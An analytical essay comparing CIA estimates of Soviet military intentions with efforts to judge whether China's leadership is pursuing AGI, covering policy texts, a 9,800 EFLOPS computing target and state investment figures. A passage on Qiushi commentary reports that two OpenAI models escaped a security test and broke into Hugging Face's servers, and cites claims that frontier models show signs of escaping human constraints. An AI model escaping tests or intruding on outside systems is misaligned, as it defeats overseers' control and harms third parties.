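The CIA missed a change in Soviet defence spending in the late 1970s, although changes ought to be easier to read than levels because a mistake about prices may affect every year similarly. Noren says the agency "missed the boat" on Soviet intentions. Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing after 1975, but the agency kept predicting that total defence spending would rise by 4% to 5% a year. In 1981 its analysts drew on more than 40 research projects about Soviet forces and concluded that spending would have to keep rising through the 1980s to pay for all the programmes under way. They found the plateau only in 1982 and announced it in 1983. Senior CIA and Defense Department officials resisted the finding, which came as President Reagan was building up American forces.

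Even with the right numbers, the analysts could not determine why the plateau occurred. They suggested production delays, shortages of energy and materials, or perhaps a decision to spend less. One draft argued that Soviet planners had built the slowdown into their five-year plan from the start, which would have made it deliberate, but the agency never issued the draft. Noren still lists the question as one for historians. The identification problem arose here even though the state paid for everything and analysts had decades of data.

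### Team B and mirror-imaging

In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let a panel of outsiders, which became known as Team B, see the same secret evidence as the government's analysts and write a rival estimate of Soviet aims. Hard-line members of a presidential advisory board had proposed the exercise because they thought the official estimates were complacent.

One of Team B's main accusations was mirror-imaging, which the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* defines as assuming that other countries' military goals come from the same factors, aspirations and values as America's. According to Team B, the official analysts thought Soviet leaders were as appalled by nuclear war as Americans were and so mainly wanted to prevent it. Team B thought Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win one.

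Team B's charge of mirror-imaging had some merit. Garthoff is scathing about Team B in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, but he too gives several examples of it. In 1954 American analysts expected the Soviet air force to have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, because American planners with the same bombers would have wanted to refuel them on the way to another continent. The Soviets acquired about 70. The analysts also thought of Europe and Asia as "peripheral" targets, and in 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to want 250 launchers for medium-range missiles. It eventually had 709. They were also puzzled by heavy Soviet spending on air defences that could not stop American bombers, and some decided that one of the systems must be for shooting down ballistic missiles. In fact, Soviet planners were also worried about the air forces of nearer countries.

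But assuming that an adversary is different can be just as misleading. In 1964 the official estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, on the theory that a few hundred were enough for deterrence. It had 1,371. Some mirror-imaging would have improved this forecast, because the United States also wanted deterrence and, as Garthoff points out, had nevertheless decided to build more than 1,000.

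Team B went furthest in treating the Soviet leaders as unlike Americans, and its forecasts were worse. It expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It found no evidence of a Soviet method for detecting submarines without sonar and thought this was ominous. It also denied that the civilian economy was holding back the military build-up, while growth in military spending was slowing. Team B and others called the growth of the Soviet missile and bomber force unprecedented. The Soviet Union had added 1,050 launchers and bombers between 1968 and 1972, but the United States had added 1,060 in the five years before that.

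Officials have since declassified most of Team B's records, and Garthoff judges that virtually all the team's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. He has seen no evidence that Soviet leaders ever thought they could gain the superiority needed to win a nuclear war, though he accepts that nobody can fully resolve the question even now. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) is much more favourable to Team B, crediting it with exposing mirror-imaging and the habit of assessing each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. That is a reasonable defence of the questions Team B asked, but it doesn't show that its conclusions were right. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* also found some of the criticisms valid, especially the technical ones, but said that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one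 segment of opinion. The panel's conclusions were therefore fairly predictable from its membership.

In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, Bush conceded that there was "very little hard evidence" about what the Soviet Union wanted its strategic forces for. The estimate he was sending out presented two lines of argument without choosing between them, which was probably the honest thing to do after three decades of counting Soviet weapons.

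### What agencies and leaders pay attention to

In *Knowing the Adversary*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compares three theories of how governments judge an adversary's intentions. The first is that they look at the adversary's actions that require a sacrifice, such as withdrawing troops. The second is that they look at its military capabilities. The third, her own theory of selective attention, is that what observers notice depends on their personal biases and on the organisations they work for.

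Yarhi-Milo tested the theories on British assessments of Nazi Germany and on American assessments of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan, using 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She found strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two. Intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's weapons, which they also worked hardest to collect information about. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts, and sometimes disregarded costly actions. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's summary of her argument, leaders often ignored their own experts.

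This explains how people form judgements but not whether the judgements are right, and vivid impressions have a mixed record. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in 1938 and wrongly concluded that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped persuade him that Soviet policy really was changing. By contrast, in 1984, the year before Gorbachev took power, the CIA's economists correctly expected the Soviet economy to stagnate, but thought this was unlikely to bring in leaders with significantly different foreign policy aims by 1990.

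### From missiles to chips

An analyst who multiplies China's accelerator count by Nvidia's American price has done only the first half of the CIA's calculation, which is to estimate what the chips would have cost an American buyer. To estimate what China gave up for them, she also needs Chinese prices for chips, electricity and engineers. If she later finds that Chinese-made chips cost twice what she thought, her estimate of China's effort will double even though China has no more computing power than before.

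Mirror-imaging is probably the bigger danger. Americans who look only for giant clusters may dismiss Chinese robotics as peripheral, much as earlier American analysts dismissed missiles aimed at Europe. They may also look for a hidden purpose in spending that seems wasteful to them, as some did with Soviet air defences. But the 1964 missile forecast shows the risk of overcorrecting, because Chinese officials may sometimes want a large cluster for the same reasons Americans do.

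The Soviet case also shows that it is harder to infer a state's motives from its total spending when part of that spending is a response to the observer. Garthoff says American analysts almost never considered that their own country's policies might be changing Soviet intentions. Yet CIA papers in 1988 found that Soviet planners used intelligence about Western weapons when deciding what to build. Similarly, some of China's spending on chips is a response to American export controls.

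In other ways, AI is a harder case. The Soviet state paid for its own missiles, whereas companies pay for much of the world's AI computing. Because a nuclear missile has no civilian use, Lee, Rosefielde and the CIA could at least agree that the money was buying military power. Analysts of AI cannot assume that money spent on chips is meant for AGI.

Analysts of AI spending also have less time than Cold War analysts did. The CIA took about seven years to notice that Soviet weapons purchases had stopped growing. An analyst who took that long to notice a change in China's AI spending could miss the whole of the 15th Five-Year Plan.

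## What do Chinese plans and party texts say about AGI?

The CIA read Soviet intentions well in 1953, when its analysts only had to check whether Georgi Malenkov was sincere about a policy he had announced. Analysts of China's AI policy also have many announcements to check, because Chinese leaders, ministries and party journals publish a great deal about AI. A few of these texts contain the Chinese term for AGI, but the term has two meanings, and officials who use it seldom say which one they mean.

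### How analysts read official texts

Analysts usually begin by asking who approved a text. Readouts (the short official summaries of Politburo meetings) and Xi's speeches rank highest. Documents that bind the whole government, such as Five-Year Plans and the opinions of the State Council, China's cabinet, come next. A ministry's plan binds mainly that ministry and its local offices. Party newspapers and journals rank lower, although an article counts for more if a senior official has signed it.

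| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout or speech by Xi | The top leadership | The readout of April 2023 that contained the term for AGI |
| Five-Year Plan or State Council document | The central government | The 15th Five-Year Plan |
| Ministry plan | One or more ministries | The target for computing capacity in 2030 |
| Party journal article by a senior official | The official, and to some extent the ministry | The state security minister's *Qiushi* article of April 2026 |
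| Party journal article by a writer with no stated post | The editors who accepted it | The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 on global AI governance |

Texts tend to be more specific further down this ranking. In 2023 the Politburo mentioned AGI in a single clause, with no date, budget or definition. A ministry's officials may specify how many chips they want in one building, but they can't speak for Xi.

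Analysts also compare each text with its predecessor, because officials reuse old wording and a change is often deliberate. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, gives two examples in the DigiChina forum. The 14th Five-Year Plan mentioned commercial spaceflight once in passing, and the 15th listed it as one of ten "new industries", which looks like a real rise in priority. The 14th plan also called once for strengthening the role of companies in innovation, and the 15th devoted a whole chapter to it. Murphy takes this second change as an admission that the problem had got worse, so more emphasis can be a sign of failure as well as ambition.

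The simplest systematic method is to count words. AI comes up far more often in the 15th plan than in its predecessor, but the term for AGI appears in only one clause. Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong built a more elaborate measure, the Policy Change Index, described in *Reading China* (2018). They trained a machine-learning model on five years of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, to recognise which articles the editors had put on the front page. They then tested it on the following quarter's articles. If it did much worse, the editors had probably changed their priorities. For example, if the model scored 80% on the old articles and 60% on the new ones, the index for that quarter would be the difference, 20 points.

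Chan and Zhong ran the method on newspapers going back to the early years of Communist rule, and the index picked up the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the economic reforms that began in 1978. The model needs no theory of Chinese politics, so analysts cannot simply find what they expect. The method is much less useful for AGI, because it measures which subjects editors promote to the front page. One clause in a long readout would hardly affect the index, and somebody would still have to work out what the clause means.

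### One phrase with two meanings

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo held its usual spring meeting on the economy. According to the readout, the leaders wanted officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), create an "innovation ecosystem" and guard against risks. This was the first time China's top leaders had used the term, according to ChinaTalk.

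The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, combines the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, *rengong zhineng*, with *tongyong*, which means something like "all-purpose" or "in general use". Officials often use *tongyong* for ordinary things. In the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other agencies, "general purpose" computing means the ordinary kind, as opposed to supercomputers and machines for AI. In the English phrase "artificial general intelligence", "general" describes the intelligence and suggests a mind as versatile as a person's. The Chinese phrase can mean this too, but it can also mean a single system with many uses, which ChatGPT already was in 2023.

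The leaders did not say which they meant. Party newspapers and journals in China often explain a major announcement afterwards. A couple of months later, an opinion article in the *People's Daily* referred to the meeting and distinguished "specialised" AI from *tongyong* AI. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that this distinction was between systems that do one task and systems that do several, and that the article did not mention machines that could outthink people. The article also described *tongyong* AI as still in its "early stages". The believer replies that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so the Politburo must at least have discussed machines with human-level intelligence. That is plausible, but such a discussion would not show that the Politburo accepted the idea.

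The article is decent but inconclusive evidence for the weaker meaning. It has much less authority than a readout, and its definition may be one that the Politburo never agreed on. In February 2025 the same newspaper published an article much closer to the stronger meaning. In it, Gao Wen, who heads the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. "Strong AI" can't mean merely a chatbot with many uses, so it is a less ambiguous term that the Politburo could have used in 2023.

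Lower officials' responses to the Politburo's phrase are also evidence of what it means. The ministry's funding round, with its projects of 1,024 GPUs, suggests that its officials didn't think the leaders wanted human-level AI soon. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced their own AGI initiatives, pooling computing power and data for research on large models. *Chasing Artificial General Intelligence* (Tao, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the consultancy Sinolytics, treats the Guangdong and Anhui guidelines as a result of the Politburo's phrase and as aimed at building AGI. ChinaTalk's sceptic finds that the details mostly concern healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

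Both accounts fit the local plans. Local officials' careers depend largely on jobs and growth, so they would probably have filled their plans with applications in hospitals and traffic whichever meaning of AGI they had in mind. These applications therefore barely help to distinguish the two meanings (their likelihood ratio is close to 1). The officials also discussed brain-inspired AI and models that reason about cause and effect, which they would have needed less if they had wanted only a more versatile chatbot. This research is slightly better evidence, but mainly of what the scientists advising the provinces wanted.

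### From the 2017 plan to the 15th Five-Year Plan

The term had appeared before 2023, in the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, in which the government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Tao and colleagues note that the drafters listed AGI theory as a topic for exploratory research, and that the central government had not formally made AGI a policy goal as of March 2025. Qian thinks readers could safely take the 2017 term to mean general-purpose AI. On either interpretation, Chinese planners have accepted exploratory research on the subject for nine years, so its appearance in a plan is by itself poor evidence that their views have changed.

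In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI with a lecture by Zheng Nanning, the professor who thinks AGI must sense and adapt to its surroundings. Three months later Zheng told China's main AI conference that a system should take a broad objective, divide it into tasks, act on them and use the results to improve itself. If he told the Politburo the same thing, its members have heard a fairly ambitious account of AGI. But in the official readout, Xi emphasised self-reliance and an "orientation towards applications". The readout carries more authority than Zheng's views, and Xi may have wanted to hear from a scientist without wanting to adopt his research programme.

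The State Council's August 2025 opinions on "AI+" were much more specific. They set targets for the use of AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes AI+ as linking AI to science, industry, culture, public services and governance. China could meet the adoption targets without any progress towards AGI. ChinaTalk's sceptic had already joked that the initiative's name meant "AI + literally anything but AGI", after DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang to discuss the government's 2025 work report. The report included no push towards AGI, whether or not Liang had asked for one. It mentioned AI+ again and promised AI-enabled phones and computers.

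The 15th Five-Year Plan is the highest-ranking recent text to contain a term that some translate as AGI. In Qian's translation, the plan encourages innovation in several kinds of AI, including robots and groups of cooperating agents, and calls on researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Triolo also uses "artificial general intelligence", but Johanna Costigan, in the same forum as Triolo, prefers "general-purpose AI" and thinks the adjective describes the tool's uses.

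Qian defends the stronger translation by pointing to the next sentence, in which the drafters promote "general-purpose large models" alongside models for particular industries. They call the general-purpose models *tongyong* too, but treat them separately from *tongyong* AI. If the two were the same, the drafters would have been asking researchers to find a way to build something that Chinese companies already sell. This is a good argument that the drafters meant something that does not exist yet, but it doesn't quite establish that they meant a machine as capable as a person. A robot that could do most jobs in a warehouse and also cook dinner would be new and very general too, and it would fit with the robotics mentioned earlier in the sentence about *tongyong* AI.

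The rest of the passage is about using AI. The drafters want "high-value application scenarios" to drive the deployment and improvement of models. Elsewhere in the plan, they ask officials to lower the cost of computing for small firms and collect data for particular industries. They also use a mild verb, "explore", for AGI, whereas Martin Chorzempa finds repeated calls in the plan to "accelerate" the development and spread of AI, along with military metaphors about storming fortified positions. Qian notes that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

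Later official commentary has the same emphasis. In August, Chen (2026) explained China's approach to AI governance in a *People's Daily* article, *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, and listed what the country would do during the plan period. The list includes basic theory, chips, cloud platforms, data sets, open-source software and green computing centres, but not the exploration of AGI. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". In terms of the four beliefs, the plan is good evidence that its drafters think AGI may be possible and worth some research, but nothing in it suggests that they think AGI is near or decisive.

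China's leaders might be hiding what they think about AGI, since foreign governments read these plans. In early 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang promised that China would not join in "unrestrained international competition", which ChinaTalk's believer dismisses as diplomacy intended to avoid alarming Washington. That may be right about Ding, but a Five-Year Plan is harder to use in this way because thousands of officials take their instructions from it. If its drafters had left out a national priority to mislead foreigners, they would have misled the provinces as well. The leadership could more plausibly hide a small project than a mobilisation of the whole country.

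### A target of 9,800 EFLOPS

In September 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published its own plan for information and communications from 2026 to 2030. The plan calls for China to have 9,800 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing capacity, the kind suited to AI, by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. China had 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier.

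To reach the target by the end of 2030, capacity has to grow about 4.5 times in four and a half years. The annual growth rate, g, must satisfy

(1 + g)^4.5 = 9,800 / 2,185 ≈ 4.49,

which makes it about 40%. If capacity kept growing at 177% a year instead, China would pass the target around December 2027. By the end of 2030 it would have about 214,000 EFLOPS, some 22 times what the ministry asked for. Nobody should expect such growth to last, but even at half that rate China would get there before the end of 2028.

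The target looks harder in absolute terms. Growth of 177% means that China had about 790 EFLOPS in mid-2025 and added about 1,400 in the following year. If it kept adding 1,400 a year, it would have about 8,500 at the end of 2030. Reaching 9,800 requires about 1,700 a year, so the ministry's officials are assuming that construction will keep expanding, though much more slowly than it has recently.

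A government could set so modest a target and still expect AGI by 2030. Officials who will have to answer for a target have good reason to choose one they can meet, especially when American export controls make the supply of chips uncertain. Jeremy Wallace, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese clean-energy plans have tended to "under promise, over deliver". China added 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021 and 315 in 2025, and Wallace says that the results far exceeded the plan for those years.

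The ministry seems to have set a low computing target before. In their 2023 plan, MIIT and the other agencies aimed for a total of just over 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for AI. Official figures imply that AI capacity was more than seven times that by the middle of 2025. Part of the difference may come from measurement, because Tao and colleagues describe the 2023 target using a high-precision number format, and chips can do many more calculations per second at lower precision. The drafters justified the target by citing demand from factories, banks, hospitals and schools, and also mentioned the metaverse.

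A low target is therefore only weak evidence against a belief in AGI. The analyst who gives a 20% probability that a country's leaders expect AGI within ten years might think that a ministry serving such leaders would still choose a target this low 60% of the time, and that other ministries would do so 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.75, and her probability would fall from 20% to 16%. She would learn even less from the 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in the same plan, because it covers all kinds of information infrastructure.

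Ministry officials want the chips put in clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators, including some of at least 100,000. China already had 52 facilities with more than 10,000. Three years earlier, the same ministry's AGI projects were aiming for 1,024. The larger clusters suggest an interest in frontier models, although Chinese planners might just want their own companies to keep up with American ones.

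In March the Five-Year Plan used "explore" for "ultra-large" computing clusters as well as for AGI, as Triolo's summary shows. Within six months a ministry was asking for the clusters to be built and had given a figure for their size, so "explore" is not always a polite way of dismissing an idea. There would be more reason to think that Beijing was becoming serious about AGI if a ministry gave researchers a deadline for it or said what would count as achieving it.

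### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

The strongest language about advanced AI comes from a text much lower in the ranking. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, which Trivium China (2026) ranks as the Party's top theory journal, published an article on the problems of governing AI globally under the name Qing Yuan, with no post or institution listed. Qing (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, lists familiar dangers, including faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing also writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

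This takes up one sentence of a long article. Most of the rest is about slow negotiations, overlapping international bodies and poor countries' lack of computing power. Qing wants governments to set firm limits and keep AI under human control, but leave industry room to experiment. Qing also says international cooperation should start with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. Qing does not propose slowing AI down and never uses the term for AGI.

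According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls the passage the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But Qing's article has only the authority of *Qiushi* itself, without the added weight of a minister's rank that some articles there have. Higher-ranking texts from the same months are milder. In his July speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Xi asked for systems to monitor AI's risks and "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", in ChinaTalk's translation. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six risks from AI. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that one was a threat to the security of China's political regime. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen Yixin put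 social stability first and didn't mention human extinction.

Other party publications took a different view earlier in the year. In June Yang Jianlei, one of three contributors to Hongqi Wengao's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), argued that AI is a tool of production and that people do not want it to become a separate "mind". He worried that exaggerated ideas about AI could lead to strategic mistakes, and hoped that foreign restrictions would push China away from what he saw as the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity. Leaders who agreed with Yang would have little reason to race for AGI, and even less reason to build giant clusters for that purpose.

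A July commentary on *Qiushi*'s own website is closer to Qing's article. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026) responded to an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong called loss of control an increasingly accepted risk, but attributed the most extreme fears to foreigners. One was Elon Musk's view that AGI, for which Zhong used *tongyong* AI in its stronger sense, might threaten human survival. Zhong also quoted Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears come from projecting human behaviour onto machines. Four months later, Qing stated the danger to human survival without attributing it to anyone. The wording changed, but the two writers may simply have had different opinions.

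The translation of Qing's phrase, 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), is also disputed. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. *Baofa* can describe the outbreak of a war or a sudden boom, and Chinese has a more literal word for an explosion, *baozha*. On the looser reading, Qing may have meant only that AI is improving very quickly. But in the paragraph just before the warning, Qing writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution", and that the limits of their abilities are hard to predict by traditional methods. This makes the stronger reading more likely, since an intelligence explosion usually means AI improving itself faster and faster.

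Qing may also have had diplomatic reasons for stressing the danger. Immediately after the warning, Qing writes that such risks cross borders and that no single country can manage them alone. Later Qing praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China helped to establish in Shanghai in 2026, and criticises "certain countries" for their export controls. A writer who wants other governments to join a Chinese-backed organisation has a reason to make the problem sound grave. The timing also fits, because Xi was to meet Trump in Shenzhen three days later. This does not mean that Qing was insincere. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that worried American researchers.

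The article is fairly good evidence that *Qiushi*'s editors consider it acceptable to write about AI as a possible threat to human survival. On 27 November they published a shorter version on their website, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), and kept the sentence unchanged. The article is much weaker evidence about the Politburo, whose members could tolerate the warning without sharing it. If they had wanted to adopt it, the official Chinese record of Xi's meeting with Trump would have been an obvious place to start, but jacquesthibs found that record short, with little detail about AI.

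## Is Chinese state spending on computing a bet on AGI?

On 31 July 2026, Jiang Yi, a spokesman for China's top economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), gave reporters a figure of 4 trillion yuan (about $589 billion) for new direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030. His briefing was largely about infrastructure and economic growth, which had slowed from 5.0% in the first quarter to 4.3% in the second, according to the official figures that Wang (2026) reported. Someone who already thought that China was racing to build AGI could still take the 4 trillion yuan for the AGI budget.

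Officials group computing with water, power grids, telecommunications, urban underground pipes and logistics as the Six Networks. Zhao (2026), in *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated*, puts the expected investment in all six at 25 trillion yuan over five years. Computing would get about 4 trillion yuan, or 16% of the total, while power grids and pipes would each get about 5 trillion or more. Zhao also cites a forecast by the brokerage Caitong Securities that investment will rise by 50.9% in computing and by 108% in pipes. A large increase in computing investment therefore doesn't show by itself that the state is betting on AGI.

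### Four other reasons to build

A government that gave AGI no chance might still want computing to support growth, create customers for Chinese chips, use surplus wind and solar power, or spread ordinary AI through industry. In the model where a government spends x = (pV + B)/c − 1, these motives either raise B, the value of computing apart from AGI, or lower c, the cost of computing. For example, c is low in a province with wind power that nobody else can use. If c fell from 2 to 1 for the industrialist, with p = 0 and B = 20, it would raise its spending from 9 to 19 without changing its belief about AGI.

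The motives do predict different patterns of spending.

| Motive | Where the money goes | Which chips | When officials speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | A few huge clusters for the best laboratories | The best on sale anywhere | When a rival advances |
| Growth | Many sites, alongside pipes and grids | Any, though Chinese chips keep the money at home | When the economy slows |
| Self-reliance | Chip factories, and data centres that buy from them | Chinese, even if they are worse | When Washington tightens export controls |
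| Surplus power | Provinces with too much wind and solar power | Any | When wind and solar farms outgrow demand |
| Spreading AI | Sites of all sizes, with networks linking them to users | Cheap ones that suit everyday work | When businesses want more computing |

Plenty of evidence suggests that growth is one motive. In May, another NDRC spokesperson, Li Chao, described the networks as a powerful lever for domestic demand, according to Xu's *NDRC: Advancing Major Project Construction* (2026). The day before Jiang's briefing, the Politburo asked for stronger "counter-cyclical adjustments", meaning support for the economy when it is weak, according to Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026). In the Chinese summary carried by the business news outlet Yicai, the Six Networks come directly after a sentence about expanding domestic demand, while AI+ comes later,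 in a passage about modernising industry. Total investment in China fell in the first seven months of the year, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland. Sun Xuegong, a researcher at the NDRC, told state television that the Six Networks and some other facilities would bring in 7 trillion yuan in 2026 and support investment growth.

Growth explains why the programme exists better than why it includes computing. Laying pipes employs a lot of builders, and The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) mentions construction work during the property downturn as one reason for doing it. But much of the cost of an AI data centre is chips, and buying them creates hardly any work for builders. Officials who wanted only jobs would have chosen more pipes, so they must also have some use for the computing in mind.

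Chinese planners seem to want computing partly as a way to use electricity. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma 2026) compares the energy plan of June 2026 with its predecessor. The old plan listed data centres under "new infrastructure" and discussed building them efficiently. The new plan refers to "computing power" and treats it as a source of demand that planners should connect directly to wind and solar farms. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions where grid operators most often have to turn away wind and solar power. Ma infers that Beijing wants data centres to absorb the surplus, partly because China's solar panel exports, which reached a monthly record of 68 gigawatts in March 2026, have provoked a backlash abroad.

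This explains well where the data centres are, but their location does little to rule out a belief in AGI. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that green electricity costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, and that the air there is cold enough to help with cooling for nearly ten months a year. A government that wanted to train enormous models would like those conditions too. When the wind dropped, however, officials who mainly wanted to use up spare power would let the data centres slow down, while officials in a race to build AGI would burn coal to keep expensive chips busy.

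The network's design best fits the spread of ordinary AI. *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, describes large centres in places with plentiful energy, medium-sized ones near the main computing hubs, and small "token factories" close to users. (A token is the unit, often a piece of a word, in which AI models process text.) Officials want to link these sites so that work can go wherever there is spare capacity, much as a grid moves electricity. A September report by Yicai describes uses in Hebei province that don't require AGI, including safety monitoring in steelworks, medical insurance for 75 million people and lorry scheduling.

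The same network would be poorly suited to a crash programme to build AGI, though someone who suspects a race could argue that it would let Beijing take over the country's chips in an emergency. More than 60% of China's computing capacity is already under unified monitoring, according to Yicai, but monitoring is much less than control. It would also be hard to train one model on different makes of chip hundreds of miles apart, because chips working on the same model have to exchange data constantly. Planners who wanted to keep the option of a crash programme would do better to buy identical chips and put them in one place.

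### What does 4 trillion yuan show?

Jiang attributed the 4 trillion yuan figure to estimates by unnamed "relevant institutions" and did not present it as a budget, as Liu (2026) reported in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*. For power grids and pipes, by contrast, he used a phrase meaning "plan to invest". Xinhua's English-language report *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) leaves out the institutions and says the networks "are expected to receive" the money, so foreign readers got a firmer figure than the one Chinese reporters had heard.

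He also said that computing relies mainly on investment by companies. In June, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (Zhang, 2026) had reported the NDRC as saying that market forces would play a "decisive role". According to The Straits Times, government bonds and state policy banks should pay for most of the programme's flood defences and water projects, while companies should pay for most of the power, computing and communications.

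"Companies" includes state-owned ones, so the category mixes state and private money. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of 2026, up from 9.1 billion a year earlier. Its two state-owned rivals increased their computing spending even faster. The government can pressure all three more easily than it can a private company. But Tencent, a private company, reported capital spending of 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter, more than three times what China Mobile spent on computing in six months.

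The figure is also lower than projected company spending. Spread evenly over five years, 4 trillion yuan is 800 billion a year. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that Chinese AI capital spending will reach 932 billion yuan in 2026 and more than 1.2 trillion in 2027. That forecast covers only 13 listed firms, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

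If the two figures covered the same things, those firms would account for at least 2.13 trillion yuan, over half of the five-year total, by the end of 2027. That would leave

(4,000 − 2,132) / 3 ≈ 620 billion yuan

a year for 2028 to 2030, so spending would have to fall by about half. If the 13 firms merely held their spending at 1.2 trillion a year, they would reach about 5.7 trillion by 2030 without help from anyone else.

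The two figures probably don't cover the same things. Rhodium counts the firms' spending on AI infrastructure, some of which may be abroad, while the institutions may have counted only certain kinds of project in China. "New" direct investment could also mean investment beyond some existing level, which would imply a much bigger expansion, but Jiang gave no baseline. An analyst can't treat an estimate as a decision by the state without knowing who made it, what it covers and what it is measured against.

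Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the NDRC would have published a number like this if China's leaders expected AGI within ten years. She might put the chance at 85% if they didn't expect it, because the NDRC has good reason to advertise investment when growth is slowing. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, and her probability that the leaders expect AGI rises from 20% to 21%.

An analyst would learn more from what the state adds to company spending. Companies build data centres that they expect to make money. A government that thought AGI would decide the balance of power would value data centres more than their owners did, and would subsidise extra ones that companies considered unprofitable. That subsidy is the figure to look for. Direct state investment has been fairly small. Asia Financial, in a newsletter that seems to date from 2025, puts state funding for AI data centres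 at 24.7 billion yuan in the previous year, about 3% of the 800 billion. This leaves out cheap land and loans and discounted electricity, so the true subsidy is larger.

Bloomberg (2026) reported in June that officials were discussing a data-centre plan funded mainly by government debt. Such funding would be much better evidence that the state cares about computing for its own reasons, although Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the talks were at an early stage. Trivium China pointed out that officials had already used the plan's figure of 2 trillion yuan 18 months earlier. The plan would also require at least 80% of the chips to be Chinese, which would be a strange rule if the government wanted the most powerful computers as soon as possible.

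The NDRC doesn't seem to be in a hurry either. Jiang warned that companies and provinces must not all rush to build computing networks at once, and that supply should match demand at a controllable cost, according to Securities Times' *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026). A government that thought it had three years to win a decisive race to AGI would probably worry less about cost. But the warning is only weak evidence against a belief in AGI, because preventing waste is part of the NDRC's job and local officials had already built data centres that stood partly idle. A planner who expected AGI might well want to stop provinces from wasting chips that a national laboratory could use.

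### Paying extra for Chinese chips

The Chinese state's clearest sacrifice in computing is to favour Chinese chips that are often worse than foreign ones. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers benefit from procurement rules, tax breaks and informal pressure on state-linked data centres to stop buying from Nvidia. These measures guarantee the chipmakers some customers while their products improve. Li Chao said in May that officials were also guiding developers to adapt Chinese models to Chinese chips.

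The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut large data centres' power bills by up to half, but only if they used Chinese chips. These chips tend to need more electricity for the same work, which the discount can offset. If they needed 40% more, an operator that would pay 100 yuan to power Nvidia chips would pay 140 yuan to power Chinese ones, or 70 yuan with the full discount.

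An electricity discount is an odd way to get more AI, because it is worth most to operators with the least efficient chips. A government that wanted as much AI as possible would pay for computation and let operators choose the hardware. The discount makes more sense if local officials want to help Chinese chipmakers, use up spare power, or both.

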